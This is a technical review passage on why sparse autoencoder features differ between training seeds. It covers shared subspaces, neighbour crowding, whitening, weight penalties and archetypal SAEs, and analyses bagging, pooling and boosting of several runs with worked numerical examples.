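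To see which of these occurs in practice, they trained five types of SAE on Llama and reconstructed each manifold from a growing number of selected features. The reconstruction kept improving even when the number of features was well above the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, which they interpret as dilution. In the manifold for years, some features followed the last digit, so they were active every ten years, and others followed the decade.

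Bhalla and colleagues use geometry to argue that different seeds can produce different but equally valid decompositions, but the main text of their paper does not compare seeds. Paulo and Belrose had earlier suggested something similar, that separate runs might find different ways to break up a nonlinear feature into linear ones.

### Different features in the same subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues used their 96 GPT-2 runs to test the related idea that every run may cover the same region of activation space but learn different directions within it. If so, a run's unstable features should occupy fewer dimensions than its stable ones, and the unstable features should occupy the same dimensions in every run.

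They measured the number of dimensions by effective rank. Let $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ be the singular values of the matrix whose columns are a group of features. These values measure how far the group extends along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each value by their sum gives shares $q_j$, and the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j q_j \ln q_j\Big).$$

A group's effective rank is $r$ if the group is spread evenly over exactly $r$ dimensions, and lower if the spread is uneven. Larger groups tend to have a higher effective rank, so Gerasimov and colleagues compared groups of equal size, averaging over 50 random samples from each larger group.

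| Reappearance in other runs | Effective rank as a share of the 768 dimensions |
|---|---:|
| At most 1% | 0.587 |
| At most 5% | 0.649 |
| At least 95% | 0.808 |
| At least 99% | 0.804 |

Unstable features therefore occupied roughly 450 to 500 dimensions, and stable ones about 620.

To check whether the dimensions were the same in every run, they took the $r$ directions that best summarised the unstable features of run $a$. They then measured how much of the unstable features of run $s$ lay in the space these directions span:

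$$\frac{\lVert \mathbf{P}^{(a)}_r \mathbf{X}^{(s)} \rVert_F^2}{\lVert \mathbf{X}^{(s)} \rVert_F^2}.$$

The columns of $\mathbf{X}^{(s)}$ are the unstable features of run $s$, $\mathbf{P}^{(a)}_r$ projects them onto the directions from run $a$, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The score is the share of the features' total squared length that lies in the subspace spanned by run $a$'s directions. Directions from another run scored nearly as high as a run's own.

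A high score is weaker evidence when $r$ is large, since 450 randomly chosen dimensions out of 768 would capture 59% of the squared length on average. Gerasimov and colleagues found stronger evidence that the region is specific to unstable features. They trained a linear classifier to pick out one run's unstable features from their decoder vectors alone, and it worked almost as well on another run.

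Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable features it found with the share of the features it flagged that were unstable, was about 0.73 for features that never reappeared and about 0.67 for those that reappeared in at most 10% of runs. Since only around a tenth of features are unstable, labelling every feature unstable would score about 0.2. A feature's direction is thus a fairly good guide to whether other runs will find it.

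### A synthetic model of the mechanism

Gerasimov and colleagues then built artificial data to test whether sharing a subspace is enough to make features unstable. They placed 100 ground-truth features in 32 dimensions, 80 in generic directions and 20 in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features, all with coefficient 1. On average, between one and two of the eight came from the plane.

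TopK SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 ordinary features almost perfectly. The planar features reappeared only about a quarter of the time, and the learned features matched them poorly. But the subspaces the runs learned for the planar features were clearly more alike than random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed the dimension of the shared subspace and the value of $k$.

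Different choices of direction within the plane probably don't fully explain the mismatch. With four evenly spaced directions, every direction in the plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, which gives a cosine similarity just above the usual cut-off of 0.7. Two runs that each learned several well-spread directions inside the plane would therefore have matched on most of them. Only a quarter of the features reappeared, which suggests that the learned features also mixed in directions from outside the plane.

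The data contained enough information to recover the planar features, at least approximately. Gerasimov and colleagues selected activations for which the SAE used exactly one unstable feature, and subtracted the contributions of all the other features. If the SAE has identified the ordinary features correctly, the remainder is close to one true planar feature. Sorting these remainders into 20 clusters and using the cluster centres as features brought the dictionary much closer to the ground truth. The procedure requires the number of planar features as an input, so it is a diagnostic and not a training method. Explained variance did not improve when they kept the new features fixed and retrained the encoder, so features closer to the ground truth do not necessarily improve reconstruction.

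Gerasimov and colleagues present the shared subspace as one mechanism that can by itself produce unstable features. They do not claim that it explains every unstable feature in a real language model. GPT-2 also differs in scale, since its unstable features occupy hundreds of dimensions instead of two.

### Crowding by similar neighbours

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* found that features with many close neighbours were more stable than isolated ones. The synthetic model suggests the opposite, which was also the paper's initial hypothesis. The reasoning was that every run would be forced to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave room for rotation.

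The paper measures crowding as a feature's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. A logistic regression uses this and five other statistics from a single run to predict whether the feature is stable. The other five are how often the feature is active, its average coefficient when active, how much reconstruction worsens without it, the length of its encoder vector and its encoder bias.

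The paper scores predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen stable feature ranks above a randomly chosen unstable one. Guessing scores 0.5. On Pythia-70M at $k = 64$, all six statistics together scored 0.869, crowding alone scored 0.816 and activation frequency alone scored 0.610.

Crowding alone could produce accidental matches. The paper tested this by randomly rotating the other run's whole dictionary, which preserves its internal geometry but destroys any real correspondence. Crowding then predicted the closest matches no better than chance. Crowded features also behaved like their matches. In the most crowded tenth of the dictionary, the coefficients of stable features and their counterparts had a median correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.87 in the most isolated tenth. The matches therefore seem to be real rather than just nearby directions in a shared subspace.

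This result is compatible with the effective ranks that Gerasimov and colleagues found. In a GPT-2 run, roughly 1,600 unstable features occupy about 500 dimensions, or about three per dimension, while roughly 8,500 stable features occupy about 620, or about 14 per dimension. These ratios are rough because the ranks come from samples of equal size, but they suggest that stable features are more tightly packed. In the synthetic model, the unstable features are the more crowded ones, with ten features per dimension in the plane and 2.5 elsewhere. That model shows that a crowded plane can make features unstable, but crowding does not appear to distinguish unstable features from stable ones in these language models.

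Why crowded features are more stable remains uncertain. The paper suggests that crowded regions may represent important concepts, for which every run learns many features, while isolated features arise by chance from the starting weights. The evidence is a correlation, and no experiment changed the crowding to test whether stability would change too.

The prediction is still useful because it can flag doubtful features without a second training run. A classifier fitted on Pythia-70M scored 0.846 on Pythia-160M, compared with 0.852 for one fitted on Pythia-160M itself. On GPT-2, the Pythia-70M classifier scored 0.772, compared with 0.823 for one fitted on GPT-2, provided that each statistic was rescaled to GPT-2's range. Classifiers transferred less well between stages of training. One fitted after 50 million tokens scored only 0.697 on the same model after a billion tokens.

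### Rare features and weak features

Unstable features are active less often than stable ones, but it is doubtful that a shortage of training examples explains their instability in general. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, the average unstable feature was active on about 1.8 million training tokens, and training on ten times as many tokens barely reduced the share of unstable features.

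Activation frequency was also a poor predictor of stability, scoring 0.610 on Pythia-70M and 0.494 on GPT-2, where it was no better than guessing. Removing it from the six statistics did not make the predictions worse. The comparison left out features active fewer than 100 times in 1.3 million tokens, so it is weak evidence about extremely rare ones. But after a billion training tokens, this rule excluded less than 3% of the Pythia-70M dictionary at $k = 64$.

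A feature's strength seems to matter more than its frequency. A feature's average coefficient when active scored 0.780, and the damage to reconstruction from removing it scored 0.802. This agrees with the masking experiments, in which removing unstable features did little harm. If a feature barely affects the loss, the loss does little to favor one version of it over another. But researchers measure these statistics after training, so the direction of cause is unclear. A feature may have small coefficients because it matches nothing in the network well.

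### Whitening the activations

If unstable features lie in directions that barely affect the loss, giving those directions more weight should make them more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by replacing the ordinary squared error with

$$\mathbf{r}^{\top}(\boldsymbol{\Sigma} + \lambda \mathbf{I})^{-\alpha}\,\mathbf{r}.$$

Here $\mathbf{r}$ is the residual, $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that prevents directions with almost no variance from dominating. At $\alpha = 0$ this is the ordinary loss. As $\alpha$ rises to 1, errors count for more in directions where activations vary little. Raising $\alpha$ could reduce the share of unstable features, as the weak-signal explanation predicts, but it substantially lowered explained variance.

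The change is closely related to whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, argue that whitening makes the loss surface smoother and training less sensitive to its starting point. They illustrate this with two features in two dimensions, computing sparsity and recovery of the true features for every pair of directions. The sparsest dictionaries recovered the true features best only when the data was whitened.

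On Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, whitening lowered average explained variance from 0.837 to 0.794 for TopK SAEs and from 0.813 to 0.772 for ReLU SAEs. It also raised the accuracy of single features on classification tasks from about 75% to 81% for both types. Sarawatula and Klindt report five scores, but none measures agreement between seeds, so their language-model results don't test the claim about starting points.

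### Penalising large weights

Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the squared size of the weights, a standard way to narrow the choice among solutions that fit equally well. Their SAEs for Pythia-70M kept every decoder vector at length 1, so the penalty effectively applied only to the encoder. The share of live features that met Paulo and Belrose's full matching rule rose from under 2% to about 35%.

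Much of this rise comes from a smaller dictionary. At $k = 40$, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 features alive. About 600 of those (35 per cent) were shared, compared with at most about 330 in the full dictionary without the penalty. The number of shared features roughly doubled, while the proportion rose more than tenfold. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, but they did not train a smaller SAE without the penalty to check. They do not report explained variance for the language-model SAEs, although the penalised ones were often among the best on a set of benchmarks that included how well the SAEs preserved the model's predictions.

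The baseline was also unusually poor. Without the penalty, the average similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour in another run was at most 0.32, compared with about 0.19 by chance. In the neighbour-crowding study, which used the same model and layer, the average was 0.79. The dictionaries differed in size and $k$, but a gap this large suggests that the baseline SAEs had not trained for long enough. A weight penalty might help much less in well-trained SAEs.

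### Putting the features in order

Matryoshka SAEs require a few nested groups of features to each reconstruct the activations on their own. Wang and colleagues' ordered SAEs extend this requirement to the first n features in the list, for every n. They prove that when the data already determine the dictionary up to order, the best ordered SAE also gets the order right. Getting the order right cannot by itself raise agreement between runs, because features are matched regardless of order. Any gain must come from the extra requirements on the early features.

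On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 features and nine seeds, the early features of ordered SAEs agreed more across seeds than those of Matryoshka SAEs. Against the Matryoshka version that draws its group sizes at random, this advantage disappeared between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 features. Over the whole dictionary, ordered SAEs agreed less than Matryoshka SAEs. They also reconstructed activations slightly worse, so Wang and colleagues compared checkpoints with similar loss.

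The late features may differ between runs because training hardly changes them, since they take part in fewer of the reconstructions that the loss covers. When Wang and colleagues used the same seed but different training text on Pythia-70M, the average similarity over the whole dictionary reached 0.8. They suspect that the late features stayed close to their shared starting weights. With different seeds, such weakly trained features would start out different and stay different.

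### Anchoring features to the data

The strictest of these constraints comes from Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*. An ordinary SAE can place a feature anywhere in activation space. An archetypal SAE must build each feature as a weighted average of real activations,

$$\mathbf{f}_i = \sum_{j} w_{ij}\,\mathbf{a}_j, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1,$$

which confines the features to the region that the data enclose. A relaxed version allows small departures from this region.

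For TopK SAEs on the image model DINOv2, the average cosine between matched features of different runs was about 0.5. Older dictionary-learning methods agree more between runs than standard SAEs but reconstruct less accurately. Fel and colleagues report that archetypal SAEs were about as stable as these older methods without compromising reconstruction, and that the relaxed version reconstructed as well as the best standard SAEs. The result has not carried over to text so far, since Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on language-model activations.

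Runs can agree on a dictionary that differs from the ground truth, so Fel and colleagues also tested whether their SAEs recovered known classification directions and separated artificial mixtures of images. They report better results than with standard SAEs.

Gerasimov and colleagues avoided most of the drop in explained variance on GPT-2 by selecting features from several runs instead of changing the SAE type or the loss function.

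## Averaging and pooling independent runs

If each run finds only some of the available features, several runs together should find more. Gadgil and colleagues define an ensemble of $J$ SAEs as a weighted sum of their reconstructions:

$$\hat{\mathbf{a}} = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \alpha_j\, g_j(\mathbf{a}), \qquad \alpha_j \ge 0.$$

Here $g_j(\mathbf{a})$ is the reconstruction from run $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its weight in the sum. The SAEs share an architecture and training settings. The sum combines their outputs, not their parameters, so the order of the features in each run doesn't matter.

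### One long dictionary

The definition mentions only reconstructions, but people who use SAEs want features and coefficients. Writing out each reconstruction supplies them:

$$\hat{\mathbf{a}} = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \alpha_j \Big( \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i^{(j)} \mathbf{f}_i^{(j)} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}^{(j)} \Big) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(\alpha_j c_i^{(j)}\big)\, \mathbf{f}_i^{(j)} + \sum_{j=1}^{J} \alpha_j \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}^{(j)}.$$

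The right-hand side has the same form as the output of a single SAE whose dictionary joins the $J$ dictionaries into one with $mJ$ features. Each coefficient is the original one multiplied by the weight of its run, and the decoder bias is the weighted sum of the separate biases. Gadgil and colleagues apply the weights to the coefficients rather than the features so that the features keep length 1.

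For ReLU SAEs that all receive the same activation, the ensemble is one larger ReLU SAE. Multiplying a sum by a positive weight before or after ReLU gives the same result, so each $\alpha_j$ can go into the encoder rows and biases of its run. An ensemble of TopK SAEs is not generally equivalent to one larger TopK SAE, because each run keeps its own $k$ largest sums, whereas a single TopK SAE with $kJ$ active features would rank all the sums together and might take most of them from one run. The decoder side of the result holds for both ReLU and TopK SAEs.

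### Naive bagging

The simplest ensemble gives every run the weight $1/J$, so its output is the average reconstruction. Gadgil and colleagues call this naive bagging. Ordinary bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, trains each model on a different random resample of the data and averages the predictions. Naive bagging skips the resampling and changes only the seed. This isolates the effect of the starting weights and avoids the memory and storage that resampling would need, since SAEs often train on millions or billions of activations.

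The argument for averaging is standard in statistics. Let $\bar{\mathbf{g}}$ be the average reconstruction of an activation $\mathbf{a}$ over all possible seeds, and let $V$ be the expected squared distance between one run's reconstruction and $\bar{\mathbf{g}}$. The ensemble's error is the sum of two gaps, one between $\mathbf{a}$ and $\bar{\mathbf{g}}$ and one between $\bar{\mathbf{g}}$ and the ensemble's output. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, whose expectation is zero because the first gap is fixed and the second averages to zero over seeds.

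The second gap equals

$$\frac{1}{J} \sum_{j=1}^{J} \big( g_j(\mathbf{a}) - \bar{\mathbf{g}} \big).$$

Its squared length contains $J^2$ products. The products of two different runs average to zero because the runs are independent, and the $J$ products of a run with itself average to $V$ each. Dividing by $J^2$ leaves $V/J$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{a} - \hat{\mathbf{a}} \rVert_2^2 = \lVert \mathbf{a} - \bar{\mathbf{g}} \rVert_2^2 + \frac{V}{J}.$$

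Adding runs shrinks the second term, the variance, towards zero but doesn't change the first term, the squared bias. The squared bias contains every error that the runs share, such as the error from an L1 penalty making coefficients too small.

The proof treats the training data as fixed. If the choice of text were also treated as random, the runs' errors would be correlated, because runs trained on the same text all pick up its peculiarities. Averaging over seeds therefore cannot remove errors that come from the data.

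The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much error comes from differences between seeds, since averaging eight runs should remove seven-eighths of the variance. From the errors that Gadgil and colleagues report for one run and for eight, these differences made up about 18% of a single run's squared error on GELU-1L (a one-layer language model), 29% on Pythia-160M and 77% on Gemma 2 2B. The three models had different types of SAE, so the spread is weak evidence of differences between the models themselves.

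$V$ measures disagreement between the runs' reconstructions, not between their features. In the earlier example of activations spread around a circle, two runs could learn features at different angles, with none in common, and both would still reconstruct every activation exactly. $V$ would then be zero, and averaging would not improve the reconstruction.

### Half of every orphan

Suppose, for example, that the activation is $(3, 2, 1)$ and the possible features are the three coordinate directions. Run A has learned the first and second, so its reconstruction is $(3, 2, 0)$, with a squared error of 1. Run B has learned the first and third, so its reconstruction is $(3, 0, 1)$, with a squared error of 4. Averaging the two reconstructions gives $(3, 1, 0.5)$, which halves the two features that only one run learned and has a squared error of $1^2 + 0.5^2 = 1.25$.

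This is half the two runs' average error of 2.5, but still worse than run A alone. Averaging is guaranteed to improve on a typical run, but it may do worse than the best one.

| Feature | Coefficient in run A | Coefficient in run B | Entries in the ensemble | Total | Needed |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| $(1, 0, 0)$ | 3 | 3 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| $(0, 1, 0)$ | 2 | none | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $(0, 0, 1)$ | none | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

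The shared feature appears twice in the combined dictionary, each time at half weight, so the two copies add up to the right amount. Each orphan appears only once, at half weight, so averaging halves the contribution of any feature that only one run found. These missing halves make up the entire remaining error, $(0, 1, 0.5)$.

The combined dictionary can reconstruct the activation perfectly with coefficients 3, 2 and 1, but an ensemble weight applies to a whole run. Giving both runs a weight of 1 would restore the orphans but count the shared feature twice, for an output of $(6, 2, 1)$ and a squared error of 9. The best pair of weights for this activation, about 0.82 for run A and 0.27 for run B, still leaves a squared error of 0.73.

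The same reasoning extends to any number of runs through the reappearance probability. Suppose a feature has a chance $p$ of appearing in each run, should contribute with coefficient $c$, is perpendicular to the other features, and has no substitute in the runs that lack it. Its expected squared error is $c^2(1-p)$ in a single run and

$$c^2\Big[(1-p)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{J}\Big]$$

in an average of $J$ runs. With a great many runs, a feature that appears in 90% of them goes from an error of $0.1c^2$ to $0.01c^2$. One that appears in 10% goes only from $0.9c^2$ to $0.81c^2$. Naive bagging helps least with the features that a single run is most likely to miss.

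Real runs usually have substitutes for a missing feature, because a run that lacks it may represent the same part of the activation with other features. In the circle example, each run's features would enter the average at half weight, and together they would still reconstruct every activation exactly. Averaging always shrinks the coefficients of orphans, but it worsens the reconstruction only where the other runs have no substitutes.

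The rescaling does not change when each feature is active, so users can still check whether a feature responds to a given passage. But it affects experiments that remove features, because deleting one copy of a shared feature removes only $1/J$ of its usual contribution and leaves the other copies in place. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that this redundancy is one reason naive bagging did badly on a test that removes a fixed number of features.

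The combined code is also far from sparse. On Pythia-160M, each TopK SAE had 16,128 features and kept 128 active. Eight of them together have 129,024 features and up to 1,024 active on one token, although the activation has only 768 dimensions. Each SAE's code is as sparse as before, but the combined code has too many active features to satisfy the spark condition for uniqueness. Gadgil and colleagues found it generally impractical to train a single large SAE with as many active features as naive bagging, even with a very small sparsity penalty.

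They present the variance result mainly as motivation, and note that a theory linking reconstruction to identifiable, human-interpretable features would be more useful. The example supports that caution. The average has a lower error than a typical run, but its coefficient for each orphan is no closer to the correct value than the coefficient from the run that found that orphan.

### Pooling the reproducible features

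Gerasimov and colleagues also start from independent runs but remove duplicate features and end with a dictionary of ordinary size. They go through the features run by run and add each one to a pool unless its cosine similarity with a feature already there is at least 0.7. They then use the same runs to estimate each pooled feature's reappearance probability.

The first version of a feature to enter the pool represents all the later ones, so the pool's contents can depend on the order of the runs. In the earlier example of splitting, one run had $\mathbf{f} = (1, 0)$ and another had $\mathbf{g}_1 = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $\mathbf{g}_2 = (0.8, -0.6)$. If $\mathbf{f}$ enters first, it excludes both $\mathbf{g}_1$ and $\mathbf{g}_2$, because its cosine with each is 0.8. If $\mathbf{g}_1$ and $\mathbf{g}_2$ enter first, both stay, because the cosine between them is only 0.28, and $\mathbf{f}$ is left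 out.

Gerasimov and colleagues build a new SAE from the pool with 16,384 features, the same number as each source SAE for GPT-2. Their main version uses the features with the highest reappearance probabilities. For comparison, they also build one from the features with the lowest probabilities and one from a uniform random draw. They tune each new SAE for about two million tokens, compared with the billion tokens each source SAE trained on.

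Selection is necessary because unstable features accumulate in the pool as runs are added. After duplicates are removed, a feature that every run finds appears only once, while each run adds its own unstable features. But the pool also contains moderately reliable features that any given run may miss. A feature with a reappearance probability of 0.6 is absent from 40% of runs but will almost certainly be in a pool of ten runs. Selection can use these features in place of the unstable ones that a single run would include. In one construction, every selected feature started with a reappearance probability of about 0.3 or more, whereas about 10% of the features in a standard run have a probability of 0.05 or less.

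A few runs give most of the benefit. With four source SAEs, high-probability features already made up most of the selection, and the share of unstable features fell further as the pool grew. With only four sources, the probabilities are coarse estimates because they rest on very few comparisons.

After tuning, the SAE built from the most reproducible features had nearly the same explained variance as a standard TopK SAE, which reached 0.892 in the main comparison of SAE types. The SAE built from uniformly drawn features did about as well or slightly worse (the paper describes it both ways). The SAE built from the least reproducible features did much worse than these, and worse than an SAE trained from random weights on the same two million tokens. Unstable features may be a poor starting point because they occupy fewer dimensions than stable ones, which would leave parts of the activation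 space poorly covered.

Gerasimov and colleagues also ran the pooled SAE through four tests from SAEBench, a collection of benchmarks for SAEs:

| Test | Standard SAE | Pooled SAE |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Accuracy of machine-written explanations | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a misleading cue with 20 features | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Disrupting one concept, and not others, with 20 features | 0.107 | 0.090 |

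The pooled SAE scored higher on the two tests that read features and lower on the two that remove them. The differences are small and reported without error margins, so they show that the pooled SAE is competitive but don't establish that it is better at one kind of task.

The construction achieved low instability with little loss of explained variance, which changing the loss function or SAE type did not achieve in the same study. In their ICML abstract, Gerasimov and colleagues report "no evidence" of a trade-off between stability and explained variance in this setting. The result does not extend to a single training run, because the construction needs several complete runs.

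Tuning also undid some of the selection. None of the chosen features had a probability near zero before tuning, but some moved towards lower values afterwards. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions help reconstruction and are not just random artefacts. That fits their finding that the unstable features of different runs lie in roughly the same subspace. Selecting features one by one can leave too few in that subspace, and the reconstruction loss would then pull some features back into it, in directions that other runs do not share.

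### Coverage or consensus

Naive bagging and the pooled SAE both combine independent runs, but bagging keeps every feature for coverage, while the pooled SAE is meant to keep the features that runs have in common. Bagging would retain Paulo and Belrose's orphan feature for country names in Supreme Court citations, along with the roughly 11,500 other features that a ninth run at that dictionary size adds to the first eight. The pooled SAE would probably discard the orphan because too few runs contain it.

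Consensus has the stronger case for summarizing what a layer usually does. In the masking experiments, stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction, and a pooled SAE is no larger or denser than an ordinary one. There is also some evidence that another run would find its features. This doesn't show that the features are correct, because if every run absorbs a parent feature into its child, the absorbed version will easily pass the selection.

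An auditor who wants to rule out a rare behaviour has more reason to keep features that only one run found, since one of them may be the only trace of that behaviour. Naive bagging keeps them, but an ensemble of eight scales each one to an eighth of its original strength and mixes it with thousands of seed-dependent features that may correspond to nothing the network uses.

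## Boosting: training each autoencoder on what the others missed

Naive bagging trains every SAE on the same activations, so they learn many of the same features. Gadgil and colleagues' other ensemble method, boosting, trains the SAEs one after another, and each learns to reconstruct the residual left by the earlier ones.

### The algorithm

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train an SAE on the activations in the usual way, then freeze its weights.
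2. Pass each activation through this SAE and subtract the output, which leaves a residual.
3. Train a second SAE from new random weights, with the residuals as both its input and its target.
4. Freeze the second SAE, subtract its output from the residuals, and continue in the same way until there are $J$ SAEs.

Let $\mathbf{r}_j$ be the vector that SAE $j$ receives. Then

$$\mathbf{r}_1 = \mathbf{a}, \qquad \mathbf{r}_{j+1} = \mathbf{r}_j - g_j(\mathbf{r}_j),$$

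and training minimises the average of

$$\mathcal{L}_j = \lVert \mathbf{r}_j - g_j(\mathbf{r}_j) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{c}_j),$$

where $\mathbf{c}_j$ holds the coefficients of SAE $j$. This is the ordinary SAE loss with the residual in place of the activation. The weight $\lambda$ is the same at every stage.

A new activation must pass through the SAEs in the order in which they trained, because each one needs the residual from the one before. The ensemble adds all the outputs at full weight:

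$$\hat{\mathbf{a}} = \sum_{j=1}^{J} g_j(\mathbf{r}_j), \qquad \mathbf{a} - \hat{\mathbf{a}} = \mathbf{r}_{J+1}.$$

Adding up the subtractions gives the second equation, which means that the last SAE's error is the whole ensemble's error. As in naive bagging, the features of all the SAEs form one long dictionary.

### An example with three stages

Take the activation $(3, 2, 1)$ again, and let each stage use one feature at a time. Suppose the three coordinate directions occur in many different combinations in the data, so each is worth learning separately.

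| Stage | Residual received | Output | Residual left | Squared error |
|---:|---|---|---|---:|
| 1 | $(3, 2, 1)$ | $3 \times (1, 0, 0)$ | $(0, 2, 1)$ | 5 |
| 2 | $(0, 2, 1)$ | $2 \times (0, 1, 0)$ | $(0, 0, 1)$ | 1 |
| 3 | $(0, 0, 1)$ | $1 \times (0, 0, 1)$ | $(0, 0, 0)$ | 0 |

The outputs add up to exactly $(3, 2, 1)$. Each feature appears in only one stage and keeps its full coefficient, whereas naive bagging halved every feature that only one of its two runs found.

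Now suppose the first stage returns 2.7 instead of 3. It leaves $(0.3, 2, 1)$, and if the next two stages work as before, the residual is $(0.3, 0, 0)$. Removing it requires another feature along $(1, 0, 0)$, which the first stage already has. Learning this copy reduces the squared error by 0.09, as much as learning a new feature of the same strength would. The loss has no term that compares a stage's features with those of earlier stages.

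If the first stage returned 3.3, the leftover would be $-0.3$. Coefficients cannot be negative, so a later stage would need the feature $(-1, 0, 0)$. Its cosine with the original feature would be $-1$, so it would look entirely new even though it only corrected the first stage's error.

The sparsity rule affects whether using a copy lowers the loss. An L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.6$ would shrink the coefficient from 3 to 2.7, but the next stage has the same penalty, and its best coefficient for the leftover 0.3 is $0.3 - \lambda/2 = 0$. In this simple case, L1 shrinkage alone gives no reason to relearn the feature. With JumpReLU, the penalty is $\lambda$ for each active feature, so using a copy lowers the loss on an input if the squared error it removes, $0.3^2 = 0.09$, is more than $\lambda$. TopK has no penalty, so removing any leftover lowers the loss if one of the $k$ places is free.

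In some cases the best second stage is a copy of the first. Suppose the activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and each stage has four features and uses one at a time. The best first stage has its features at right angles, for example at $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$. It reconstructs the activation $(0.87, 0.5)$ as $(0.87, 0)$ and leaves a residual of $(0, 0.5)$, which points along its second feature. Every other residual also lies along one of the same four directions. A second stage with the same four features therefore removes all the remaining error, which is 18% of the original squared length, and no other set of four can do so. Four of the ensemble's eight features are then duplicates.

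### Why later stages still find new features

Learning a copy of an earlier feature usually reduces the loss less than learning a feature that the earlier stages missed. In the first example, the leftover of 0.3 contributes 0.09 to the squared error, while a missed feature with coefficient 1 contributes 1. If both occur equally often, learning the missed feature helps about 11 times as much. The copy helps more if its leftover occurs more than about 11 times as often, so a later stage can still correct a small error in a common feature before it learns a rare feature that no stage has found.

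*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a well-trained dictionary to differ from its residual. It derives conditions under which small changes to the coefficients cannot improve the loss, and these conditions rule out learned concepts that are too similar to patterns in the residual. A stronger sparsity penalty loosens the restriction. SAEs trained on OWT, a collection of web text, violated the conditions on code, so the restriction may not hold for text that differs from the training data.

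Gadgil and colleagues compared features from the first and last SAEs of boosted ensembles. They report that the first SAEs tend to learn broad features and the last ones learn specific features that apply to fewer examples. Their evidence is one machine-written description for each SAE:

| Language model | First SAE | Last SAE |
|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | The word "where" | Technical terms and symbols in equations |
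| Pythia-70M | "Your" and related pronouns | Statistical significance and associated numbers |
| Pythia-160M | Programming concepts and technical terms | Programming text with terms such as "syntax error" and "Java" |
| Gemma 2 2B | Software settings and programming elements | Numerical references, and words about documentation, permissions and experiments |

These examples are weak evidence, because a single feature cannot represent a dictionary of many thousands and the pattern is hard to see even in the table. Pythia-160M fits it best. For GELU-1L, the first feature covers one word and the last covers technical vocabulary in general, which is arguably the opposite of the claim. In some rows the features also concern different subjects, so it is unclear what makes one more specific than the other.

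A count of which features are active together covers the whole dictionary. Gadgil and colleagues use a score called connectivity, from earlier work by Fel and colleagues:

$$\text{Connectivity} = 1 - \frac{1}{m^2}\,\lVert \mathbf{C}^{\top}\mathbf{C} \rVert_0.$$

Each row of $\mathbf{C}$ holds the coefficients for one input, $m$ is the number of features, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_0$ counts the nonzero entries. An entry of $\mathbf{C}^{\top}\mathbf{C}$ is zero if its two features are never active on the same input, so despite its name, the score is the share of feature pairs that never occur together.

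Boosting eight SAEs raised this score from 0.307 to 0.945 on GELU-1L, from 0.912 to 0.986 on Pythia-160M and from 0.768 to 0.989 on Gemma 2 2B. Naive bagging left it almost unchanged, because its SAEs all activate in similar patterns.

The increase implies that the later stages differ considerably from the first. On GELU-1L, 69% of the pairs within a single SAE were active together at least once. The first stage of a boosted ensemble is an ordinary SAE, and its internal pairs are one sixty-fourth of all the pairs in an ensemble of eight. Of the remaining pairs, only about 4.5% were ever active together.

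A high score mainly shows that features are seldom active on the same input, though Gadgil and colleagues interpret it as diversity. Rare features raise the score whether or not they are new or meaningful, and a dictionary full of dead features would score close to 1. The result is better evidence than the table of descriptions that later stages learn more specific features, but it cannot show that these features represent new concepts.

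### A bound that assumes most of its conclusion

Naive bagging reduces the variance between runs but not their shared error, the squared bias. Gadgil and colleagues argue that boosting addresses the bias. Let $\bar{\mathbf{g}}_J(\mathbf{a})$ be the average reconstruction of $\mathbf{a}$, over all possible seeds, by a boosted ensemble of $J$ SAEs. Their proposition depends on two assumptions.

The first is that the bias on a new activation $\mathbf{a}^*$ exceeds the average on the $N$ training activations by at most a constant $\varepsilon_G$:

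$$\lVert \mathbf{a}^* - \bar{\mathbf{g}}_J(\mathbf{a}^*) \rVert_2^2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert \mathbf{a}^{(n)} - \bar{\mathbf{g}}_J(\mathbf{a}^{(n)}) \rVert_2^2 + \varepsilon_G.$$

The second is that the average on the training activations falls to some constant $\varepsilon_I$ or below as $J$ grows. Substituting this into the first inequality gives the result:

$$\lVert \mathbf{a}^* - \bar{\mathbf{g}}_J(\mathbf{a}^*) \rVert_2^2 \le \varepsilon_I + \varepsilon_G \quad \text{as } J \to \infty.$$

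The proof adds only that substitution. Neither constant has to be small, so the bound does not imply that boosting reconstructs well. The bound would also hold for naive bagging under the same first assumption, with $\varepsilon_I$ set to bagging's average squared bias on the training data, so it gives no reason to prefer one method over the other.

Gadgil and colleagues concede that the proposition is "not surprising" given its assumptions. They value it for identifying two ways boosting can fail. New activations may be unlike the training data, or the constraints on each SAE may be too tight for the ensemble to fit even the training data.

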